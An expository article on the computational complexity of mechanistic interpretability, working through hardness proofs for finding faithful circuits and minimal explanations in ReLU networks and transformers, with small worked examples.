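# Output-sensitive complexity and the intractability of mechanistic interpretability

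## Circuits, explanations and what makes a question hard

Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Much of the work is a search for the few components, among thousands or billions, that produce a given behaviour. Complexity theorists, who study how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, have proved many precise versions of this search intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve them efficiently on every network.

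The proofs mostly concern finding the best explanation of a network, usually the smallest one, and they measure running time against the size of the network. Even if that problem is intractable, an algorithm might still be useful in one of two cases. First, it could list valid explanations one at a time, and the user could stop reading after ten. Polynomial delay is the formal version of this, and it limits the wait between answers. Output-sensitive complexity is the general name for measuring running time against the number of answers. Second, all the difficulty could come from a single quantity, such as the number of inputs, that is small in the networks people care about. The formal version is fixed-parameter tractability, which confines the explosive growth in running time to that quantity. Whether either case helps depends on what counts as an explanation and on what "hard" means.

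### Networks, circuits and the faithfulness test

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study ReLU networks whose inputs are strings of 0s and 1s and whose final neuron outputs 1 if its sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a Boolean function, which assigns each input string to class 1 or class 0. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the transformers behind language models contain layers of this general kind,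 so Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, argue that hardness results for the simple networks also bear on neuron-level work in transformers.

A very small network is enough to illustrate most of the definitions. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two hidden neurons, A and B, between input and output:

- A = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
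- B = relu(x₁ + x₃ − 1)
- output = 1 if A + B − 1 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

On 0/1 inputs, A equals 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and B does the same for x₁ and x₃. The network therefore outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, so the components may be neurons, image filters, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) or the connections between any of these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case. After the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. In a two-layer transformer built only from attention heads, one kind of head copies information about each token to the next position, so the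 position of C holds information about the B before it. A second kind, the induction head, finds that information and retrieves C. Together, the two kinds of head form a circuit for continuing repeated sequences.

To learn whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. *Ablation* removes its contribution, most simply by setting its activation, the number it outputs, to zero. *Patching* replaces the activation with a reference value, which may be the component's average over a dataset or the value it takes when the network runs on some other input. (Zero is a possible reference value as well, and some authors speak of "zero-patching".) Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components S on an input x as

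M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S patched),

where f is the network and M is a score of its output, such as the margin by which it prefers the right answer.

In a *faithfulness test*, the researcher ablates or patches everything outside the circuit. The circuit passes if the altered network still behaves like the original. Practitioners often report a graded score instead; according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Complexity analysis requires a yes-or-no answer, which can be obtained by setting a threshold on the score. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) therefore allows the test to be any yes-or-no condition on a circuit and its network, such as that their outputs differ by less than some tolerance.

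On the input (1, 1, 1), A and B both equal 1 and the small network outputs 1. Ablating B to zero makes the final sum 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which still gives class 1, so the circuit {A} passes. By symmetry, {B} passes too. But {A} fails on (1, 0, 1), where A is 0. The full network outputs class 1 on this input, and ablating B changes the output to class 0.

The reference value also affects whether a circuit passes. On (0, 1, 1) the full network outputs 0, and so does the circuit {A} with B ablated to zero. But if we patch B with 1, the value it has on (1, 1, 1), the circuit outputs 1 and fails. Researchers have criticised zero ablation as arbitrary on similar grounds, because a component may never output zero in normal operation, in which case setting it to zero puts the network in a state it would not otherwise enter.

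A *local* circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour on one or more given inputs, and a *global* circuit has to do so on every possible input. In the example, {A} is a local circuit for (1, 1, 1), but only {A, B} is global. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour across a whole test dataset and then fail to do so on inputs from elsewhere, which researchers call an interpretability illusion.

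### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Other researchers explain a prediction by identifying the input features that determine it, without examining the network's internals. For an input x, a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *sufficient reason* is a subset-minimal sufficient set, meaning that no proper subset of it is also sufficient. A *contrastive reason* is a subset-minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed.

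The small network has two sufficient reasons on the input (1, 1, 1), {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, because fixing either pair at 1 guarantees class 1. Fixing x₂ and x₃ does not, because x₁ might be 0, and no single feature is enough. There are also two contrastive reasons, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Switching off x₁ alone changes the prediction, but if x₁ stays on, x₂ and x₃ must both be switched off to change it.

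Each sufficient reason here shares a feature with each contrastive reason. This holds in every network, because if the two sets had no feature in common, changing the contrastive features could change the prediction while the unchanged sufficient features forced it to stay the same. Similarly, a set of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot change the prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) states this relation and extends both notions to the global setting, where a set is sufficient only if it is sufficient on every input. In the small network, a set must contain all three features to be sufficient in this global sense.

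Bassan and colleagues, like Barceló and colleagues, call any sufficient set a "sufficient reason" and state minimality separately. Other authors include minimality in the definition and use the terms "abductive explanation" or "prime-implicant explanation". The narrower definition is the useful one for an algorithm that lists explanations, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The entries in a list of all sufficient sets would therefore mostly repeat smaller ones with unneeded features added.

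Circuits and reasons are both subsets that pass a test, but the tests require very different amounts of computation. Checking a circuit on one input takes one run of the full network and one run with the components outside the circuit ablated. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason on one input requires accounting for every setting of the features left free, and 50 free binary features have about 10¹⁵ settings.

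### The complexity classes

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The local faithfulness test is in *P* because it needs only two forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) for each given input, and each pass takes polynomial time.

*NP* contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether changing at most k features of an input can alter a network's prediction. The certificate is the altered input, which a forward pass can check. Finding that input is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with k. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-complete* for multilayer ReLU networks, meaning that it is both in NP and *NP-hard*. A problem is NP-hard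 if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

ReLU networks are hard to reason about because they can compute logical formulas. The neuron relu(1 − x) computes NOT. The neuron relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes the AND of n bits, and A and B above are AND gates of this form. OR can be built from the other two. Barceló and colleagues use these gates to convert any Boolean formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and deciding whether a formula has one is the standard NP-complete problem. Theorists call such a conversion a reduction, and nearly every hardness result about interpretability uses one.

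*coNP* is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether a given set of features is sufficient for a prediction. A single setting of the other features that changes the prediction proves the set is not sufficient, but no short certificate for "yes" is known in general. The problem is coNP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks.

The class Σ₂ is one level up, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Its questions have the form "does there exist a set such that, for all settings, …?" Whether some set of at most k features is sufficient is one such question, and Barceló and colleagues prove it Σ₂-complete. Even checking whether a guessed set is sufficient is coNP-complete. In the companion class, Π₂, the order is reversed to "for all … there exists …".

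The class *#P* contains counting problems, such as finding how many settings of the free features lead to class 1. In the small network with x₁ fixed at 1, three of the four settings do. Counting can be harder than deciding, as Barceló and colleagues showed for perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layer.

| Question about a prediction | Logical form | Multilayer ReLU network | Perceptron |
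|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter it? | there exists | NP-complete | P |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | for all | coNP-complete | P |
| Is some set of at most k features sufficient? | there exists, for all | Σ₂-complete | P |
| How many settings of the free features give class 1? | count | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, one can rank the features by how strongly each pushes towards the prediction and test the top k. This method no longer works when the network has hidden layers, and a small fixed number of them is enough for the hardness results in the table. P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of these lie inside Σ₂ and Π₂. Theorists believe that each step up is a real increase in difficulty and that #P is harder still, but no one has proved this, so hardness theorems include a condition such as "unless P = NP".

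Σ₂ can be defined equivalently using an oracle, a black box that answers any NP question in a single step. It is the class of problems solvable in NP with access to such a box, and each use of the box is an *oracle call*. In practice, algorithms for explaining networks often follow the same plan, with a logic solver or some other program as the box, and their designers count the calls. An algorithm can make few calls and still have an enormous running time, because a single call may take exponential time.

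### When the test itself is hard

Suppose the three inputs of the small network can be any real numbers, and x₂ drops from 1 to 0.99 while the others stay at 1. The full network's final sum is 0.99 + 1 − 1 = 0.99, which is still class 1. The circuit {A} gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is class 0. The circuit passed at the original point, but an arbitrarily small drop in x₂ makes it fail.

Some researchers require a circuit to stay faithful over a continuous region, such as every image within a small distance of a given image, rather than only at isolated points. Forward passes can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Ruling one out takes a *verification query*, which is a request to prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a region. Hadad and colleagues write the faithfulness test as such a query. They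 join the full network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same input, and hold the components outside the circuit at their reference values in the copy. They then have a verifier try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

Proving that circuits are faithful takes much longer than testing them on sampled inputs. On networks that classify handwritten digits, a circuit search that sampled inputs took 0.31 seconds on average, but only 19.2% of its circuits were faithful over the whole region. The same search with verification queries took about 612 seconds, and every circuit it returned was proven faithful over that region.

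Part of that difficulty is probably unavoidable. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their reduction starts from a problem that they first prove NP-complete, which is to decide whether the vertices of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

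1. Give the network one input xᵢ per vertex. For each edge between i and j, add to the output the edge's weight times relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) + relu(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ.
2. Set the inputs of one group to 1 and those of the other to 0. Edges inside a group now contribute nothing and edges between the groups contribute their weight, so the output is the total for that split. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive somewhere exactly when some split has a positive total.
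3. Shrinking all the inputs by a factor shrinks the output by the same factor and preserves its sign. If a positive output exists anywhere, one exists arbitrarily close to the origin, and a change of biases moves that neighbourhood into any region with some volume.

The third step means that nobody can escape the hardness by choosing a simple region, such as a tiny ball around one input.

Testing whether a circuit is faithful can be just as hard. If the network above outputs class 1 when its sum is zero or less and class 0 otherwise, then a degenerate circuit with every hidden neuron ablated to zero outputs class 1 on every input. This circuit agrees with the network throughout a region only if the network's sum never rises above zero there, and deciding that is the coNP-hard problem. A search that runs a thousand such tests makes a thousand oracle calls, each to a solver for a hard problem.

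### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, any algorithm for an NP-hard problem must, on some networks, either give a wrong answer or take more than polynomial time. An NP-hardness result does not identify those networks, show how common they are, or give the running time for a network of a particular size. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be slow. One that needs a quadratic number of forward passes counts as efficient in complexity theory, but on a model with a million components it would need about a trillion passes.

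The hard cases in the proofs are also artificial. Froese and colleagues encode a graph in the weights of their network, and Barceló and colleagues encode a logical formula in theirs. Nobody trained these networks on images or text, and the proofs give no reason to think that training would produce similar ones.

Adolfi and colleagues still defend worst-case analysis. They argue that so little is known about the structure of interpretability problems that it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without extra assumptions. They grant that trained networks might have a helpful structure, such as redundancy, but judge that the evidence so far is against it, since current search methods often give conflicting results and often return unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a poor search method can fail on an easy problem, and two good ones can give different results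 when the network contains several circuits for the same behaviour. Redundancy would make a circuit easier to find, but it would also weaken the case for calling that circuit the explanation.

Verifying circuits is coNP-hard, but it is still feasible for some trained networks. Hadad and colleagues' verifier certified circuits on all four of their image datasets. Those networks were small and the searches took minutes or longer, so the result gives no assurance about large networks. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their framework, and suggest looking instead for the parameters that determine how difficult a class of models is to interpret in practice.

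## Which questions about circuits are intractable

The most basic problem is finding a small faithful circuit. Given a network, one input and a budget of u neurons, the task is to find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on that input when everything else is ablated. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard and classify most of the other questions that circuit researchers ask. Nearly all of those are hard too. The exceptions have noticeably weaker requirements, and the complexity of a few questions remains unknown.

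The networks are ReLU networks of the kind described above. Their components are single neurons, and an ablated neuron outputs zero. Every sufficient circuit includes the input and output neurons, and they count towards its size, though the small examples below omit them.

### The catalogue

M(x) is the network's output on x, C(x) is the output when every neuron outside C is ablated, and M \ C is the network with C ablated. The definitions here are the local versions, and the earlier network with hidden neurons A and B can illustrate all of them.

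- A *sufficient circuit* is a set C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x). On the input (1, 1, 1), {A} is one and {B} is another.
- *Circuit ablation* asks for at most u neurons whose removal changes the output, so that [M \ C](x) ≠ M(x). On (1, 1, 1), removing A or B alone changes nothing, and the smallest such set is {A, B}.
- *Circuit clamping* fixes the chosen neurons at a given value r instead of removing them, and again the output must change. On (0, 1, 1) both hidden neurons are 0 and the network outputs class 0, but clamping A to 1 gives class 1. Clamping an output neuron is not allowed, since that would make the question trivial.
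- *Circuit patching* starts from an input y and a set X of other inputs. It asks for at most k neurons such that, when they take the values they have on y and all the others take the values they have on x, the output is M(y) for every x in X. With y = (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) as the only member of X, {A} works.
- A *necessary circuit* is a set of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Another name for it is a blocking set. On (1, 1, 1) it has to meet both {A} and {B}, so it must be {A, B}.
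- *Circuit robustness* is a yes-or-no question about a region H of the network. Does the output stay the same whichever k or fewer neurons of H we ablate? On (1, 1, 1), with H = {A, B}, the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2.
- *Gnostic neurons* respond to a particular concept. Given inputs X that contain the concept and inputs Y that do not, the task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is at least t on all of X and below t on all of Y. With t = 1, neuron A separates (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) from (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

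The global versions of ablation and clamping are especially demanding, because the output has to change on every input and not merely on some.

| Question | Local | Global | Near-optimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | ruled out |
| The same, and subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | open |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open | – |
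| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | open | – |
| Circuit ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | ruled out |
| Circuit clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | ruled out |
| Circuit patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | ruled out |
| Quasi-minimal patching | P | open | – |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | ruled out |
| Circuit robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ | open |
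| Gnostic neurons | P | open | – |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard | – |

A quasi-minimal circuit is a circuit that passes the test and has one neuron known to be necessary for passing it, though the other neurons may not be needed.

The table follows the proofs in the paper's supplement. The main text calls the global counting problems #P-complete and groups global ablation and clamping with the NP-complete problems, but the supplement proves only hardness for these. The table's entry for global robustness can be strengthened to coNP-complete. If a network is not globally robust, one set of neurons and one input are enough to prove it, because a forward pass will show the output changing. "No" answers therefore have short certificates, which places the problem in coNP.

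Gnostic neurons are easy to find because each neuron can be tested independently. An algorithm runs the network on every input in X and Y, records the activations, and counts the neurons that meet the threshold. In the harder questions, the effect of keeping or removing one neuron depends on which others are kept or removed.

A necessary circuit must meet a stricter condition than an ablation set, although the two questions have the same answer in the example. Removing an ablation set only has to make the remaining network fail, which one forward pass can confirm. A necessary circuit must also leave no sufficient circuit anywhere in the remainder. A set can meet the first condition but not the second, since removing further neurons sometimes repairs a failing network (they may have been suppressing the output). Checking a proposed necessary circuit directly means ruling out every subset of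 what is left, which is why the known upper bound is Σ₂ and not NP.

### How a search for a circuit becomes a search for a clique

A clique in a graph is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of k nodes is a standard NP-complete problem. The supplement turns any such question into a question about a local sufficient circuit. The construction assumes that the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, since a graph with fewer edges cannot have a clique of k nodes.

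1. Start with one input neuron, and set the input to 1.
2. For each node of the graph, add a vertex neuron that copies the input.
3. For each edge, add an edge neuron that computes relu(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of the vertex neurons at its two ends. It outputs 1 if both of those neurons are in the circuit and 0 if either is ablated.
4. Let the output neuron add up the edge neurons and subtract k(k − 1)/2 − 1. In this proof it outputs 1 only when the result is above zero, which means that at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons must be on. A clique of k nodes has exactly that many edges.
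5. Set the budget to k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, enough for the edges and nodes of one clique plus the input and output.

Suppose a graph has vertices a, b, c and d and edges ab, ac, bc and cd, and we want a clique of three. The network has ten neurons (an input, an output, four vertex neurons and four edge neurons), and a circuit may use at most eight. In the full network all four edge neurons are on, so the final sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the network outputs 1. The triangle a, b, c gives a circuit of eight neurons, made up of the input, the output, three vertex neurons and three edge neurons, with a final sum of 3 − 2 = 1. The edges ab, ac and cd would also give a sum of 1, but they need all four vertex neurons, which makes nine neurons in total and exceeds the limit.

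The same counting argument applies to any graph. A circuit within the budget needs k(k − 1)/2 working edge neurons, so it can include only k vertex neurons. The k corresponding nodes can have that many edges among them only if every pair is joined. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

This network computes a trivial function, outputting 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 0. It has four layers, one input and one output however large the graph is, so the same proof also rules out several attempts to confine the hardness to a small parameter. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing which neurons to keep. An edge neuron is worth keeping only if two particular vertex neurons are also kept, and those use up the budget. With the vertex neurons as inputs, nearly the same design shows that finding k input features sufficient for a prediction is NP-hard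 even with a single hidden layer, which is stronger than earlier results.

### Counting circuits and settling for less

It would help to know how many small sufficient circuits a network has, because a crude search might find one if they were plentiful. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard for both local and global circuits, whether or not the circuits must be subset-minimal. Counting subset-minimal circuits of any size is also #P-hard. The clique construction already gives most of the proof, because it preserves the number of solutions. Each clique of k nodes corresponds to exactly one circuit within the budget, so an algorithm that counted circuits would also count cliques. The example graph has one triangle, and the network built from it has one eight-neuron circuit.

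Counting subset-minimal circuits of any size is hard, but it is not known how hard it is to find one. Hard counting does not imply hard finding, because counting can be harder than finding.

A researcher might accept a circuit that is somewhat too large, or an algorithm that sometimes errs. The paper considers five compromises of this kind and reports that all five fail for sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. Two of them concern size. An algorithm could return a set that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, or it could be a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which gets within any chosen percentage of the smallest size but may slow down as that percentage shrinks. The other three concern reliability:

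- always fast, and right in all but a small number of cases;
- always fast, and right with high probability on each case;
- always right, and fast with high probability.

The results about size vary in strength. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ablation, clamping or patching can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, even a factor of 100. The same is true of necessary circuits, assuming only P ≠ NP. For sufficient circuits, which matter most in practice, the supplement rules out only polynomial-time algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size. One that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size might still exist.

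The proof for sufficient circuits also depends on a convention. It starts from the vertex cover problem, in which one picks nodes so that every edge touches a picked node, and it again represents nodes by vertex neurons. These neurons output zero on the chosen input, so ablating all of them does not change the output. The proof therefore works only if each edge neuron in a circuit must keep a connection from some vertex neuron in the circuit, even if that connection carries no signal. The proof for counting subset-minimal circuits of any size uses the same network and depends on the same convention. The clique proof does not need the convention, so the basic hardness result holds without it.

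The paper's table leaves open whether robustness can be approximated, but the supplement partly answers this. The supplement shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the largest number of ablations that a network is guaranteed to survive, even to within a fixed error.

### One input or every input

Finding a local sufficient circuit for a model M on a given input x has the form "there is a circuit C such that C(x) = M(x)". This problem is in NP because the circuit itself serves as a certificate, which can be checked using only forward passes. The global problem has the form "there is a C such that, for every x, C(x) = M(x)". A proposed circuit is no longer quick to check, because a network with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, and the circuit must match the model on all of them. The global problem therefore has the form of a Σ₂ problem, and Adolfi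 and colleagues prove that it is complete for that class.

The proof begins with a logical formula that is always true and consists of many terms joined by OR, where each term is an AND of three variables or negated variables. Deciding whether k of the terms make a formula that is still always true is known to be Σ₂-hard. The network gives each term its own pair of neurons and outputs 1 whenever some term holds, so it outputs 1 on every input. Another neuron shuts the network down if any neuron that reads a variable is missing. A global circuit must therefore keep all of those neurons, and the only choice left is which terms to keep.

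A circuit can pass every test a researcher runs and still be wrong. Suppose the terms are "x", "not x" and "y". On any input where y is 1, the term "y" alone keeps the output at 1. A researcher whose test data all had y = 1 would find this one-term circuit and confirm it on every example, but it would fail whenever y was 0. The smallest global circuit keeps "x" and "not x" and omits "y".

Adolfi and colleagues say that the jump from NP to Σ₂ partly explains interpretability illusions, and they conjecture that other questions in the catalogue have the same gap. Their explanation seems right only in a limited sense. The one-term circuit fails because passing on some inputs is a weaker requirement than passing on all of them, which would be true even if both problems were easy. The jump matters when a researcher learns that a circuit fails elsewhere and wants one that never fails, because finding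 it is a harder kind of problem and not just a matter of running a better search. The local problem is NP-complete, so it can be translated efficiently into the satisfiability of a logical formula, and programs for that task often do well in practice. The global problem has no such translation unless NP and Σ₂ coincide.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits existing methods find depend strongly on the dataset chosen to represent a concept and often fail to transfer to other kinds of data. It proposes running a discovery method on random subsamples of the data and deriving provable guarantees that the result is stable. However, a circuit can be stable across subsamples of a dataset and still be wrong outside it, as the one-term circuit was.

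The gap is easier to measure for inputs than for neurons. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) asks when an input can be removed from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. The paper contains an exact case of the same effect, though it is not about circuits and explicitly distinguishes its problem from that of Adolfi and colleagues. Simas trained a decision tree to classify handwritten digits from sixteen image blocks, each taking one of four values. On the 510 distinct held-out images, eleven blocks were enough to recover all the tree's predictions. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about four billion, the smallest sufficient set had fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. Some of these inputs look nothing like handwriting, so how much the difference matters depends on which inputs the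 system will receive in use.

The larger check was feasible because a decision tree, unlike a neural network, provides a list of the boxes into which it divides its inputs (121 here), and one can compare these boxes pair by pair.

Simas also helps explain why circuit problems fall in Σ₂. When every combination of input values can occur, the overlap of any two sets of inputs that each determine the decision also determines it. There is then only one smallest set, so there is no need to choose between sets, and deciding whether a sufficient set fits within a size limit is only coNP-complete. If some combinations never occur, there can be several smallest sets, and the problem becomes Σ₂-complete. Neurons are like the second case. If a network contains two copies of a neuron and needs only one, it has two sufficient circuits whose overlap is not sufficient, so the search has to choose a circuit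 and then check it.

### Transformers

None of the theorems in the catalogue covers attention, so they apply only to neuron-level work in a transformer's feed-forward layers. The hardness of choosing neurons does not automatically carry over to circuits whose components are whole attention heads.

Some global questions about transformers are provably intractable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, and proves that deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It contains every class in the table, and its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. A global faithfulness test makes the same kind of comparison between a network and its circuit. The theorem alone does not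 prove that this test is intractable, because a circuit is not an arbitrary second transformer. But deciding whether a transformer accepts any string at all is also intractable, and that amounts to comparing it with a circuit so heavily ablated that it rejects everything.

Verification is even harder with more realistic attention. The same paper cites a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that it is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the usual kind, when their numerical precision is finite but has no fixed limit. Undecidable means that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs.

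Both results depend on unlimited input length or precision, whereas real models have a maximum input length and fixed precision. Under those limits, a single input on which the circuit and network disagree is a short proof of failure, so the global test is again in coNP. The EXPSPACE proof also needs transformers that can encode very large counters, and the paper suggests looking for subclasses that cannot.

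*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that slightly enlarging a transformer's design can exponentially increase the number of test inputs needed to certify which function a transformer computes. The enlargement adds one attention head to the final layer and six numbers to the vector that each position carries through the network. Fixing t of the input positions divides the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks. For any function that the original design can compute, and for each block, the enlarged design can produce a transformer that matches the function except inside that block. Ruling out all these transformers requires at least one test input from each block, so the number of test inputs grows exponentially with t, even for functions that were easy to certify before the enlargement. This result limits people who see only inputs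 and outputs. Circuit researchers can also read the weights, and the theorem does not establish how much that helps.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works on verifying transformers, and those it names concern robustness to altered inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies small transformers so that claims about their circuits become easy to state and check, and does not try to verify arbitrary language models. A solver then decides whether an extracted circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared finite domain, or whether every connection left in the circuit is needed. A failed check can return a counterexample. The guarantee falls between local and global, since it covers every input in the domain but none outside it.

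### Do the hard networks resemble trained ones?

One objection is that nobody would train the clique network. It uses hundreds of neurons to copy one bit, and its connections encode a graph chosen because its cliques are hard to find.

Besides defending worst-case analysis in general, Adolfi and colleagues use the catalogue to explain how existing methods behave. Their example is a well-known automated method by Conmy and colleagues (2023), which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve NP-hard problems. They think it sometimes does well because it finds quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain both the superfluous neurons and the uneven results. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. The theorem implies that the method must fail on some network, but doesn't show whether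 it fails on GPT-2.

The result on algorithms that err in only a small number of cases does not rule out the possibility that hard networks are rare. The number of errors allowed is small relative to the number of possible networks of a given size, which grows exponentially with size. Hard networks could therefore far outnumber the allowed errors and still be a negligible fraction of the total. The supplement also only sketches the proof.

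A problem can have exponentially many candidate solutions and still have a fast exact algorithm. The supplement gives the example of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes of a network. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is another example. The fact that a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets is therefore not enough to prove intractability, though people often treat it as proof, and the paper's argument does not rely on it.

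Redundancy in trained networks may not make the search easier. In the clique network, redundancy is what makes the smallest circuit hard to find. The output requires only k(k − 1)/2 working edge neurons, but the network may have thousands. If it had exactly k(k − 1)/2, there would be no choice of which to keep, and the problem would be trivial.

Researchers lack a description of trained weights precise enough to prove theorems about. Adolfi and colleagues propose looking for one, and suggest that it could support average-case analysis in place of worst-case analysis. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of what transformers can compute in principle, names relating such formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for that field too. The catalogue rules out any fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, but how often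 methods without that guarantee will succeed remains open until someone connects the formal results to trained models.

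## Four meanings of a minimal circuit

No fast method can guarantee the smallest faithful circuit, so in practice researchers delete components until they can delete no more, and call what is left minimal. How much that word promises depends on how they went about deleting. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings, which apply to any yes-or-no faithfulness test. From weakest to strongest, a circuit that passes the test is

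- *quasi-minimal* if it contains some component whose removal makes it fail;
- *locally minimal* if removing any single component makes it fail;
- *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it passes;
- *minimum-size* if no passing circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Provided that the empty circuit fails the test, each notion implies the ones above it in the list.

### A network with sixteen faithful circuits

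Hadad and colleagues separate the four notions with a network built on XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two copies of the same bit cancel out. The network has two binary inputs and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, which leaves x₂. An ablated component contributes 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

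Of the 2⁶ = 64 subsets of the six components, 16 are faithful circuits. Since v₆ never affects the output, we can first count the faithful circuits without it. A faithful circuit that contains v₁ already has x₂, so its other components must cancel. It therefore has both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅, which gives four circuits. A faithful circuit without v₁ must compute x₂ as x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), so it has exactly one of v₂ and v₃ and exactly one of v₄ and v₅, which gives four more. Adding v₆ to each of these eight circuits gives the other eight.

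All 16 are quasi-minimal, because each contains at least one component other than v₆, and removing any such component changes the output. The eight without v₆ are also locally minimal. Three of them, {v₁, v₂, v₃}, {v₁, v₄, v₅} and {v₁, …, v₅}, are not subset-minimal because they contain the smaller faithful circuit {v₁}. The other five are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Only {v₁} has minimum size.

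(The paper offers {v₁, …, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal and nothing stronger. In fact removing any one of its five components breaks it, so it is locally minimal. The whole network, with its idle v₆, is a correct example.)

Suppose a researcher starts from the whole network and deletes components one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the circuit still passes. Whatever the order, the search removes only v₆, so it stops at five components even though a single component would pass. To shrink the circuit further, the researcher would have to delete v₂ and v₃ together, or v₄ and v₅ together, and a search that tries single deletions never does this.

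The gap can be arbitrarily large, and it does not depend on XOR. In another of the paper's examples, one hidden component carries x and two others each compute relu(x). The output is x plus one of the pair minus the other, so the pair cancels and the network outputs x for inputs between 0 and 1. The component that carries x is enough alone, but removing any one of the three changes the output. With m such cancelling pairs, a procedure that tries deleting components one at a time keeps all 2m + 1 hidden components.

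### What each kind costs to find

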